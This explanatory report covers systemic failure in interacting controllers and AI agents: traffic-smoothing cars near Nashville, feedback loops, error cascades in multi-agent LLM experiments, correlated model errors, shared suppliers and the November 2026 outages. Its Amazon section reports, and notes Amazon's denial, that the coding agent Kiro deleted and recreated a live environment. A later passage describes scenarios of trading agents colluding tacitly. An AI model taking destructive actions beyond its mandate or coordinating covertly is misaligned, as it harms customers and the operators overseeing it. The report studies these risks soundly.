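The CIRCLES research consortium then tried to damp waves on an open road. From 14 to 18 November 2022 it put 100 cars into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. More than 150,000 vehicles use the road each day, according to *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023), and the organisers expected their cars to make up 1 to 3 per cent of the traffic, with 30 to 100 human drivers around each one.

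That is harder than the task on the circle. If every human driver amplified a wave by 2 per cent, it would grow 1.8 times over 30 cars and more than 7 times over 100. To keep the wave from growing, each controlled car would have to remove about 45 per cent of it after 30 human drivers, or 86 per cent after 100.

Lee and colleagues describe a system with two layers. A central program, the Speed Planner, combined commercial traffic data with reports from the cars and sent the cars target speeds over the mobile phone network. A controller in each car decided how closely to follow those speeds. Before the trial, the team simulated combinations of two planners and 12 car controllers in stop-and-go waves, at a bottleneck and in free-flowing traffic. One car controller was a simple hand-written rule, six were versions of a controller first designed to set acceleration, and five were trained by reinforcement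 learning. The team chose a learned controller for the cars it could operate only through their adaptive cruise control (ACC), including the fleet's 97 Nissans.

This controller electronically pressed the buttons that change the ACC's speed and gap settings. Its only input about the car ahead was whether there was one within about 80 metres, not how far away it was. Hand-written limits kept the speed it requested between 20 and 73 mph, and no more than 15 mph below or 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second. The factory ACC still controlled the actual gap. The consortium was therefore adding a wave-damping program to the same general type of system that had amplified waves in the 2019 tests.

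*A Roadmap For Flow Smoothing Via Connected And Automated Vehicles(CAV) In California* (2023), from California's transport department (Caltrans), reported that initial tests showed fewer phantom jams, which have no obvious cause, but researchers were still reviewing the data. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes benefits for traffic flow from the learned controller and presents results from simulation and the road.

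*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) reports fuel savings, in simulation only, of more than 15 per cent when 4 per cent of cars used a learned controller. The saving applies to recorded drives with many stop-and-go waves, replayed on a flat, single-lane road. The researchers chose settings for the simulated human drivers that made waves grow at low speeds. When they allowed lane changes, the controlled cars smoothed the waves less, though traffic still improved. The real trial had a smaller share of controlled cars and several lanes, so its savings could well have been lower.

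According to the U.S. Department of Energy, the project officially aimed to cut energy use in stop-and-go traffic by at least 10 per cent. Such a saving is difficult to confirm on a real road. The 276 roadside cameras could record how every vehicle moved but not how much fuel it burned, so researchers must estimate fuel use from speed and acceleration. For flat roads, the formulas that Lee and colleagues used agreed to within 4 per cent with more detailed software, but that software is also a model. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) used measurements of real vehicles on rollers. Traffic also varies from one morning to the next, so a quiet week is weak evidence unless researchers compare it with similar mornings without the controlled cars.

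The study of explicit controllers judged one car with a hand-written controller in the same trial by variation in speed, which is easier to measure than fuel use. Together, the circle experiment and the Nashville trial are fairly good evidence that a few controlled cars can damp traffic waves, whether their controllers are hand-written or trained. The size of the benefit on a busy motorway is much less certain.

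### Devices that respond to the same signal

Controllers can also act together because one event reaches them all, even if nothing passes from one controller to the next. This happened during the voltage dips in Virginia and the blackout in San Francisco.

Prices can have the same effect. Electricity companies depend on customers using power at different times, and a price signal can lead them to use it at the same time. Suppose a town has 10,000 electric cars, each needing two hours of charging a night at 7 kW. If their owners plug them in at random times over ten hours, about 2,000 cars charge at any moment and draw 14 MW. The number charging would rarely differ from 2,000 by more than 100 through chance alone.

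Now suppose a cheap rate begins at midnight and every charger has a timer. All 10,000 cars start at once and draw 70 MW, five times as much, although each owner pays the lowest price. If the cheap rate lasts six hours, the chargers could instead start at random times during the first four. No owner would pay more, and the peak would fall to about 35 MW. A designer who tested only one charger would not see the problem with the original timer or the benefit of the random delay.

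Replacing the simple timers in this example with chargers that learn to predict the cheapest hour would not necessarily spread the load any better. Thousands of chargers with the same price history would tend to choose the same hour, even if they ran different models.

Some systems are meant to make everyone respond together. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) and *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) describe learned controllers that set speed limits on motorways, including Interstate 24. Every driver who passes a sign sees the same limit, and the system works better if they all slow down. Traffic then flows more smoothly, whereas chargers that respond together all draw on the same cable at the same time. Whether a common signal is dangerous therefore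 depends on what the devices share.

Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, consider what could happen if AI agents traded electricity in a smart grid. In their scenario, the agents can herd, making similar trades that cause volatile prices. Differences between agents can also cause chaotic prices, so making the agents more varied may not fully solve the problem. The scenario draws on existing research but is a thought experiment, so it can identify a possible failure but not show how likely it is.

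### Feedback through the surroundings

A controller's actions often change what it measures next. This feedback lets a single thermostat regulate a room's temperature, but with many controllers or a long delay, the correction can be too large or too late.

Route guidance is a simple example. Suppose two equally good roads lead into a city, and an app recommends whichever was quicker ten minutes ago. Road A starts with 100 more cars than road B, so the app sends drivers to B. Assume that every ten minutes the imbalance changes direction, and that its new size is 0.3 times the old one for every 10 per cent of drivers who follow the advice. The table shows the number of extra cars on road A, where a negative number means extra cars on road B.

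| Minutes | 10% of drivers use the app | 30% use it | 40% use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | −30 | −90 | −120 |
| 20 | 9 | 81 | 144 |
| 30 | −3 | −73 | −173 |
| 40 | 1 | 66 | 207 |

The size of the loop gain is 0.3 in the first case, 0.9 in the second and 1.2 in the third. The app gives the same advice in all three cases, and that advice is good for any one driver. In a trial with 10 per cent of drivers, the app would quickly even out the traffic. Once enough people had installed it, the same software would make congestion swing from road to road, and the swings would grow until nearly all its users were switching roads together.

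In this example the feedback opposes the imbalance but overshoots, because the information is ten minutes old. The repeated switching by AWS's load balancers was a loop of this kind. Other loops reinforce the original change, as power plant disconnections did in Spain. AWS and the Spanish grid both used fixed rules for these decisions.

The Nashville system also had a feedback loop. Its Speed Planner set target speeds using the controlled cars' reports and average speeds from the traffic data company INRIX, and both depended partly on how the controlled cars were driving. The INRIX averages also arrived about three minutes late, in which time a car at 60 mph travels three miles. If a controlled car slowed down to absorb a traffic wave, the planner might in principle treat its low speed as congestion and slow the cars behind it unnecessarily. This is an inference from the design, not a reported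 incident.

Lichtlé and colleagues accounted for the delay in their design. They note that a car that followed the target speed exactly might fail to smooth the waves or might leave an unreasonable gap. Their controller therefore used the target only as a guide, along with the speed and distance of the car directly ahead. In training, however, it received INRIX data from the days when the researchers recorded the original drives. The controller's driving could not change those data, so it could not learn how its driving and the planner affect each other.

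Retraining can create a slower version of the problem. Suppose a model correctly predicts that demand in a town will reach 100 MW, above the safe limit of 95 MW, unless the utility acts. The utility asks customers to save electricity, and demand reaches only 90 MW. If engineers retrain the model on that figure without recording the request, it will predict 90 MW on the next such day. The utility will then make no request, and demand will reach 100 MW.

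Lin and Zhang (2025), in *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System*, list misaligned feedback loops and retraining on biased data among the ways an AI system can fail. They classify failures but don't count incidents, so their paper doesn't show how often infrastructure operators have encountered either one.

### What learned controllers change

With a hand-written rule, an engineer can sometimes calculate whether a line or loop will be stable. The ACC rule above has one condition, which anyone can check with a calculator. The neural network that Lichtlé and colleagues trained has four layers of 64 units and more than 12,000 adjustable numbers, and no comparably simple condition covers them. The nearest thing to a written specification is the formula for its score, which penalises fuel use, hard acceleration and gaps that are too short or too long, but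 does not specify what the car should do in any particular situation.

The researchers partly addressed this problem by adding ordinary rules that override the network. If the car would reach the one ahead within six seconds, on a slightly pessimistic estimate of its speed, a failsafe brakes as hard as the controller allows. If the gap exceeds 120 metres or six seconds, whichever distance is longer, another rule makes the car accelerate. These limits make a collision less likely but do not guarantee string stability, because a car can stay well within them and still brake a little harder than the car ahead.

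A learned controller may also behave differently in conditions that its training did not include. Lichtlé and colleagues trained a controller on four recorded drives and tested it on six others, which is a fair check of whether it had memorised the first four. But all ten drives came from the same motorway, so the test cannot show how the controller would behave on a road with different drivers. Training with disturbances may help. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* describes an experiment with scaled-down vehicles on a roundabout, in which travel times were 5 per cent shorter with a controller trained with random noise than with one trained without it.

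Retraining can also alter behaviour that nobody meant to change. Darius and colleagues point out that a model may make different predictions for old data after further training. A very small change can matter in a long line of cars. If each car reduces a disturbance by 2 per cent, about 13 per cent of it is left after 100 cars. If an update makes each car amplify it by 2 per cent instead, the disturbance grows more than sevenfold. A test of one car before and after the update would have to detect a difference of 0.2 km/h in its response to a 5 km/h dip in speed.

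Updates to hand-written software can have the same effect, but engineers can usually see which lines or settings have changed. Mixing components is risky with either kind of software. The Nashville team designed its planners and car controllers to be interchangeable, so that it could choose a controller based on results less than 24 hours old. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that components with matching inputs and outputs may still cause stability problems when combined.

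Training can also make a controller account for its effect on other traffic, at least for the kinds of traffic in the simulation. Lee and colleagues write that commercial systems such as ACC focus mainly on safety and the driver's comfort, so their designers had little reason to consider cars far behind. The score that Lichtlé and colleagues used in training includes the fuel burned by the controlled car and by the 24 simulated cars behind it. An engineer could design a conventional controller for the same goal, but would first have to work out which rule achieves it.

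## What changes when the interacting parts are AI agents?

The controllers in the Nashville trial exchanged speeds and gap settings, and engineers decided in advance which numbers each would receive. Fewer of an AI agent's inputs are fixed in advance. An agent here is a language model (an AI model that reads and writes text) that uses tools, such as a search engine or a command line, and acts over many steps. A maintenance agent at a power station might read a fault report, search old repair notes, ask another agent which crew is free and then change a setting, even though no engineer specified that sequence.

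### How agents change coupling

Agents can create connections that no diagram shows. An ordinary program's code usually fixes which systems it reads, but an agent may consult a different document each time it does the same job. If the maintenance agent looks up a repair time on the telephone company's website, the station now depends on that page, possibly without anyone at either company knowing. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, points out that failures can spread through common models, shared data and synchronised automation, along paths that a map of physical links does not show. It also describes "shadow AI", which staff use without approval or records for tasks such as troubleshooting.

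Agents also pass on text whose meaning isn't defined by any interface specification. Cloudflare's proxy could detect that its feature file was too long because engineers had set a limit of 200 features. There is no such check for the instruction "hold output at 80", which could mean 80 megawatts or 80 per cent. A conventional program would reject it because it lacks a unit, but an agent might pick one meaning, carry on, and send the next agent a fluent message instead of an error code. Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, warn that agents may fill gaps in their instructions with incorrect content.

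Agents can act faster than people can review their work. Suppose an agent can make one change a minute and an engineer needs five minutes to check each one. If every change needs approval, the engineer can review only 12 an hour, and the agent spends most of its time waiting. If changes don't need approval, 48 of the 60 made each hour take effect unchecked, and later changes may build on them.

Agents could also loosen coupling. When the telephone exchange is down, an agent might find another way to send the generation schedule, much as Perrow's improvising operators would. But to do this, the agent must be free to use connections that nobody planned. An operator who removes that freedom to make the system predictable also loses the workaround.

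### How errors spread among agents

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that agents are prone to cascading failures because their abilities are uneven. An agent that does difficult work well can still make an unexpected mistake. A human colleague might question the result, but another agent typically accepts it and builds on it.

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures how a planted error affects a group of AI agents. The agents answered questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The researchers used three Qwen language models and six arrangements: agents working in sequence, voting in parallel, debating, reporting through a hierarchy, revising over a limited number of feedback rounds, or communicating in a mesh. They ran the same questions with and without the error, which was either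 in the agents' shared input or reached only one agent.

Averaged over the six arrangements, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when the error was in the shared input. It fell by only about 2 to 4 points when the error reached one agent. The shared error caused a common-mode failure, while the error at one agent could do harm only through a cascade, and the cascades in this experiment were fairly small.

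That result does not show that agents check one another's work. In the runs where only one agent was affected, the others may still have had the correct material and outweighed the mistake without noticing it. When all the agents read the same false statement, none had a better source.

Averages also hide large differences between arrangements. With one of the smaller models, an error in the shared input cut accuracy in the mesh from 38 to 8 per cent, a loss of about four fifths. In the feedback arrangement, accuracy fell from 34 to 28 per cent, a loss of less than a fifth. The two arrangements differed in the agents' instructions as well as their connections, so the mesh's extra links may not explain its larger loss.

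The largest model was the most accurate in every arrangement before the researchers planted errors, but its accuracy still fell by 21 to 33 points when the agents shared an error. A high score on questions without planted errors is therefore little assurance of robustness. The drop does not prove that larger models are more fragile, because a group that starts with more correct answers has more to lose.

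Final scores can also hide errors that one agent makes and another corrects. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) describes an experiment designed to find these errors, with 250 runs each of two-agent and three-agent chains. It splits each of the 1,250 agent answers into separate claims and scores them. Researchers can then distinguish a chain that never went wrong from one that recovered, and detect overcorrection, in which a later agent introduces errors into correct work.

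Failures can come from how agents are arranged, even when nobody plants an error. *Why do multi-agent LLM systems fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents more than 1,600 annotated records of agents at work in seven software frameworks. According to a summary in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), the researchers found 14 kinds of failure in three groups: faulty system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results. They concluded that better language models alone would not remove all of them. Because developers choose the tasks and frameworks, each failure's share of these records may not match its share in real use.

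### Predicting the spread from single agents

Yu and colleagues also tried to predict an error's effect on a whole group from measurements of each agent. They estimated how much of an error in each agent's input appears in its output, multiplied these values along each path through the group, and added the products. This is similar to multiplying the responses of the cars in a line, except that agents can have several paths between them.

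Suppose agent A passes on 80 per cent of an error to agents B and C, and each of them passes on half of what it receives to agent D. D receives 40 per cent of the original error from each, or 80 per cent if the two add up. A third agent like B and C would raise that total to 120 per cent. The error would then have grown even though each agent passed on less than it received, so testing the agents one at a time would not reveal the problem.

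The full method, which tracks several kinds of error at once, ranked experimental conditions by how strongly errors spread. Its rankings correlated with the measured ones at 0.83 to 0.85, depending on the model, compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for the best simpler method, which related the original error directly to the final answer. But the full method was hardly better at predicting the size of the changes. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the simpler method. An engineer could therefore use it to choose between two designs, but not to decide how much damage a design must withstand.

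Another AI model scored the errors. Yu and colleagues compared its scores with the average of two more AI models' scores, and agreement was 0.87 for factual errors but only 0.60 for hallucinations (invented content). Their predictions used scores from an earlier procedure, which they acknowledge this check does not validate. The drops in accuracy are stronger evidence than the predictions because accuracy measures whether the final answer was right.

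### Can a repair or a checker stop the spread?

In a separate experiment, Yu and colleagues disabled the functions of selected agents, then restored the original instructions of only one agent. When they used their method to choose which agent to restore, accuracy rose from about 17 to 31 per cent, close to the healthy group's 32 per cent. Choosing the agent whose output had changed most worked less well, because a working agent can produce bad output when it receives bad input. In a related test, that simpler rule found the faulty agent 43 per cent of the time, while a version of the new method found it 77 per cent.

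This is encouraging, but the diagnosis depends on comparing the damaged group with a reference run of the same task. Control room staff have no such run during a blackout. They might use recordings of normal days instead, but an unusual day would then look like a fault.

The researchers also gave one chosen agent additional documents. Accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points over agents with no documents, and the agents processed 16 per cent more text. The inputs contained no planted errors, so this test does not show whether the additional documents would stop a cascade.

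Another remedy is an agent that checks the others. Suppose five agents work in sequence, each spoils 4 per cent of the tasks it handles, and nobody corrects the mistakes. About 18 per cent of the results will be wrong. A checker that catches and fixes three quarters of these would reduce that to about 5 per cent. But if it also spoils one in ten of the good results, about 13 per cent will be wrong, and most of the benefit disappears. Judging a checker therefore requires developers to report both how many errors it catches and how many good results it spoils.

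*The Six Sigma Agent* proposes redundancy and consensus, with several agents doing the same work and comparing results. This can remove occasional mistakes, because agents may respond differently to the same request. It protects much less against an error in the material they all read.

### Amazon's service disruptions

The best-known reports of agents disrupting a large computing service concern Amazon, and the company disputes them. In mid-December 2025, a system that AWS customers use to examine their costs was interrupted for 13 hours. GeekWire reports that four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, an Amazon coding agent, make changes, and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". According to Financial Express' *Amazon’s AI tool took independent actions, triggered multiple AWS outages, says report*, the Financial Times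 also reported that Amazon gave its AI tools permissions similar to those of human operators and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval. A senior AWS employee called this and another outage "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, a role with the wrong access permissions, and that any developer tool or manual change could cause the same problem. The disruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions. It did not affect computing, storage or databases, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but this engineer had broader permissions than expected. It rejected the claim that a second event had affected AWS, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the other event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

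A further dispute followed in March 2026, when Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week. One lasted six hours and kept customers from checking out or seeing prices. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that somebody deleted the reference before a meeting about them. Tom's Hardware's *In wake of outage, Amazon calls upon senior engineers to address issues* reports that the briefing note described incidents with a "high blast radius", meaning they affected a lot at once. CNBC obtained a note in which the executive responsible for the site wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established.

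Amazon said that the incidents were unrelated, that only one involved AI tools, and that none involved code written by AI. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still said the cause was unrelated to AI, because its systems should not have let a user's mistake have such a wide effect. It described the meeting as routine and denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI.

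The two accounts of the December incident differ more on what to call the cause than on what happened. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment by hand, but that doesn't show whether an engineer would have. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, which could be tested by comparing failure rates for similar changes made with and without AI. Both sides' evidence has limits, because Amazon sells Kiro and the newspaper's sources were anonymous. Amazon now requires a second person to review access to live systems, a safeguard that makes sense under either account.

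The March incident that Amazon describes is a good example of coupling through text. A page went out of date, an AI tool based advice on it, an engineer acted on the advice, and the site's design spread the mistake. A person who opened the page might have noticed its age, which a summary can easily omit. However, neither this incident nor the December one is known to have involved agents misleading one another, so they are weak evidence about cascades among agents.

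### Coordination that nobody planned

Agents could also act together in ways their designers never intended. In a smart-grid scenario that Darius and colleagues published in December 2025, communication emerges among agents, and trading agents collude tacitly, keeping prices high without an agreement. Xing and Lin list unintended cooperation among the ways agents can harm a system even when each behaves as intended. Neither work reports an experiment, and agents run by different electricity companies would often have competing goals and few ways to exchange messages.

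Such coordination would matter for risk estimates that treat agents as independent. If 1,000 independent agents each had a 1 per cent chance of making a certain mistake, about 10 would make it, and almost never more than 25. If the agents could copy one another, hundreds might make it together. Testing each agent alone would give the same 1 per cent in both cases.

### From question answering to infrastructure

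Thapa and colleagues describe a general mismatch between AI security research and the conditions operators face. Researchers often assume offline evaluation, models they can inspect, and a controlled environment. Operators run old equipment continuously, buy models they cannot inspect, and may have little time to intervene.

The experiments on error spread probably differ most from real infrastructure in that a wrong answer about a Wikipedia article leaves the next question unchanged, while an agent that opens the wrong breaker changes the power flows on which every later decision depends. Laboratory results may therefore understate the harm from a single mistaken agent. They could also overstate it, because a grid has protection devices that respond to current and voltage regardless of what an agent has written. No operator would knowingly rely on agents that answer only about a third of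 questions correctly, as some of those in the experiment did before anyone planted an error. The drops of 2 to 4 and 16 to 27 points are therefore not estimates for a power grid or an airport.

The difference between an error at one agent and an error in shared material is more likely to carry over, because it depends little on the subject of the questions. Agents can correct a mistake only if at least one of them has better information. Thapa and colleagues imagine a grid operator's AI assistant that draws on manuals, incident tickets and notes on the network's layout. An attacker corrupts one of these sources, the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action, and an operator under time pressure accepts it because it looks consistent with procedure. Other tools then reuse the false information, which delays containment. An out-of-date page could have the same effect without an attacker.

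## Do shared models and suppliers make failures coincide?

Operators that rely on the same model, software or supplier can fail together without communicating, just as an out-of-date page can mislead every agent that reads it. This is a common-mode failure, because no operator's failure causes another's. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), a study of digital control systems in nuclear plants, separates such events into a failure cause and a coupling factor, which lets the cause reach several components. If ten companies run software with the same bug, the bug is the cause and their use of the same software is the coupling factor.

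According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), engineers usually measure this dependence with the beta-factor model, still the default in standards such as IEC 61508 for safety-related electronics. The model splits each component's failure rate into independent failures and failures from events that bring down the whole group. Beta is the share from these group events.

Suppose ten operators each fail on 1 per cent of days. The table compares the case where all failures are independent with the case where a tenth of each operator's failures come from a shared cause (a beta of 10 per cent).

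| | Independent | Beta of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures a day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one operator fails | 9.6% | 8.7% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 10⁻²⁰ | about 0.1% |

All ten operators fail together because of the shared cause about once in 1,000 days, or a little under three years, whereas the wait without it would be far longer than the age of the universe. An operator could not detect the shared cause from its own record, because it would fail on 1 per cent of days either way.

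Typical betas are 1 to 10 per cent for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher when components share their environment, design or maintenance. One simplification in the beta-factor model is that a shared event always disables the whole group, whereas a real supplier might serve only six of the ten operators. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) describes the alpha-factor model, which instead estimates what fraction of failures involve exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. Engineers generally have very little data for estimating those fractions.

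### Shared suppliers

The best-established case is the July 2024 update from CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company. It crashed computers running Microsoft Windows at airlines, banks, hospitals and government agencies around the world. The update affected less than 1 per cent of Windows machines, according to the US Congressional Research Service, as cited by Business Standard.

The damage was so large partly because organisations buy security software for many machines at once. If 100 airports have 100 computers each and 1 per cent of all the computers fail at random, each airport loses about one, with little disruption. If the same number fail because one airport installed the faulty product on all its computers, that airport closes.

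Otherwise unrelated businesses can depend on the same cloud supplier. During the AWS outage of October 2025, users reported trouble at Delta Air Lines, McDonald's, the payment service Venmo and the game Roblox, among others, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Amazon Web Services says issue that caused outage 'mitigated'*.

Financial authorities worry about the same dependence on AI suppliers. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, published a case study of it in *Monitoring adoption of artificial intelligence and related vulnerabilities in the financial sector* (2025). In an accompanying announcement, the FSB (2025) says that financial institutions rely on a few critical suppliers, and lists vulnerabilities related to how critical the service is, how concentrated the market is and how easily a customer could switch. The FSB also found these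 dependencies particularly hard to monitor, because data are limited and suppliers are not transparent.

*Financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, a summary from the Bank for International Settlements, distinguishes reliance on a few suppliers of hardware and cloud services from the widespread use of similar models and training data. Losing a cloud supplier could stop many banks at once, whereas banks using similar models could keep running but all sell the same asset. The summary identifies vulnerabilities to watch but does not estimate how often either kind of failure will happen.

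A firm that buys from two AI companies may still depend on one supplier for both. When Microsoft's email service failed on 12 November 2026, tools that connect OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to Microsoft 365 both began returning errors, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage*. A firm that kept one model as a backup for the other could have lost access to its email through both. Thapa and colleagues define the AI supply chain to include data sources, software libraries, hardware, cloud providers and update channels as well as the model.

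### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Even models with no supplier in common could share weaknesses. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public collections of multiple-choice answers to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In the collection covering 349 models and 12,032 questions, pairs did so 42 per cent of the time on average, compared with 13 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the collection covering 71 models and 14,042 questions, the figures were 60 and 33 per cent.

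Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers allowed for these similarities. One model from Google and one from Writer, an AI company, gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between them.

Models' wrong answers can coincide more often than random choice would predict simply because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a legal question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time, and suggests that this was often the reason. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at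 least one model was right, but the vote couldn't identify which one.

More recent models show the same tendency. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI models to judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time on one test set. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent models would. Two independent models that each err 8 per cent of the time would both be wrong on 0.64 per cent of items. At 7.7 times that rate, both would be wrong on about 5 per cent, so each would share more than half of its errors with the other.

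The researchers convert correlation into an effective number of independent judges, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* their average error correlation. The three leading models count as about 1.4 judges. Ten judges made from five smaller models, each given two styles of prompt, had a correlation of 0.21 and count as 3.5. The effective number measures how much evidence the judges' agreement provides, but does not predict how accurate their vote will be.

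Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. If 3 per cent of the labels were wrong and a model answered those items correctly, these false errors would make up more than a third of its apparent 8 per cent error rate, and other good models would appear to make the same mistakes. Hossain and colleagues corrupted up to 10 per cent of the labels and found little change in the correlation. But they report this for the ten judges made from smaller models, which were right only 63 per cent of the time, and wrong labels would matter more for the accurate models.

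*The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion after testing five models on 500 calculation problems. The correlations between their results ranged from 0.38 to 0.65. The paper concludes that the models share only some of their failures, so combining them could make a system more robust. The correlation of 0.56 reported by Hossain and colleagues falls within that range, so the two papers differ more in emphasis than in what they measured.

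Models that write software also share mistakes. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 per cent of the gain possible if failures were independent. Failures coincided even more on inputs at the limits of what a problem permits, which is a concern for infrastructure because backups matter most in unusual conditions. An earlier experiment by Knight and Leveson found the same problem in programs written separately by people, which often failed on the same inputs.

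All these tests give every model the same question. Two grid operators who forecast demand in different climates seldom have the same inputs on the same day, so their errors could occur at different times even if they used an identical model. But a heatwave covering both regions would give them similar inputs on the same afternoon, and a weakness in the model could then affect both. The tests therefore show that using different models protects operators less than it seems to, but they don't measure how often operators' failures will coincide.

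### When everyone adopts the better algorithm

A shared algorithm can also do harm when nothing has broken. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, analyse two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own staff's ranking of the candidates, which is independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for both. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

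Suppose two firms take turns to hire one candidate each from a pool of three, worth 2, 1 and 0. Each firm's staff rank the candidates correctly half the time and otherwise at random, while an algorithm available to both firms ranks them correctly 53 per cent of the time and otherwise at random. Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does. But if both use it, their two hires are worth 2.53 in total on average, compared with 2.54 if both rely on their staff. When the algorithm ranks a weak candidate first, the firm that chooses second has only the same flawed ranking to use, whereas a separate ranking by its own staff might identify a better candidate whom the first firm missed.

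Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen at any level of human accuracy, under two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top name on each list must still be better on average than the second name on that list. The firm that chooses second must also do better when the firm that chooses first uses a less accurate ranking. At least one algorithm more accurate than the humans then has this effect, but not every such algorithm does. In the example, an algorithm that is right 60 per cent of the time raises the total to 2.60, so both firms should use it.

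*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a related hiring model and concludes that monoculture there seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare. Kleinberg and Raghavan's result also depends on the firms competing for the same candidates. It could apply to companies bidding for the same repair crews after a storm, but not to two water companies that use the same program to find leaks in their own pipes.

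### The outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, several large organisations had technical failures, including the FAA's ground stop. Many people suspected a common cause, and Senator Josh Hawley said a coincidence would be the greatest in history, according to *Tech outage wave reaches US government, Trump says all is 'fine'* (2026). The organisations gave separate explanations, most of them brief.

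| Organisation | Date | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 12 November | Software defect, extra traffic and missing capacity |
| FAA | 13 November | Badly installed network device |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | Software bug |
| Apple | 17 November | Internal update |
| Marriott | 17 November | Technical issue |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | 17 November | Scheduled maintenance |

Microsoft gave the most detail about its outage. Requests to its online services pass through gateway servers. In July it began deploying a software change with a defect that only certain workloads would trigger. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) explains that Microsoft's tests missed the defect because they used different traffic and weaker hardware. About 15 hours before the outage, an automatic resilience measure moved traffic from Teams, its chat and meeting service, onto the gateway that also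 carries email. Nearly 14 per cent of that gateway's capacity was already offline.

Microsoft's servers began to freeze during peak hours in the United States. The system redirected their requests to the remaining servers, and within two hours more than 80 per cent of the servers were unresponsive. Restarted servers froze again under the waiting traffic, much as in a metastable failure. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that the company's later review ruled out a cyberattack and the use of AI tools.

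T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, said in the Los Angeles Times article *'It's not fine'* that so many failures were statistically improbable by pure coincidence, and suggested a shared supplier, update or dependency, such as AI. That probability depends on how often such outages normally happen. If independent outages large enough for the national news occur once a week on average, the chance that at least one week in a year has six or more is about 3 per cent. If they occur twice a week on average, it is about 58 per cent.

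The number six also depends on which failures people count. Protos' *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (2026) includes failures at United Airlines and the payroll company Workday, and a disruption of about an hour to the National Weather Service's website. Few people would remember the website disruption if flights had not been disrupted the week before. Rumours of a cyberattack planned for 17 November had also spread on social media, according to UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November 17* (2026), so users were ready to see that day's failures as connected.

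Rob Karas, an official at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), said on 18 November that his team had compared the previous week's network outages with those of the 52 weeks before. MeriTalk (2026) reported that they were up a little but not significantly. This is the best evidence against an unusual surge, although Karas gave no figures. Taken literally, his phrase "last week" includes the Microsoft and FAA failures but excludes the four on 16 and 17 November. The total number of outages could also stay level while large ones became more frequent.

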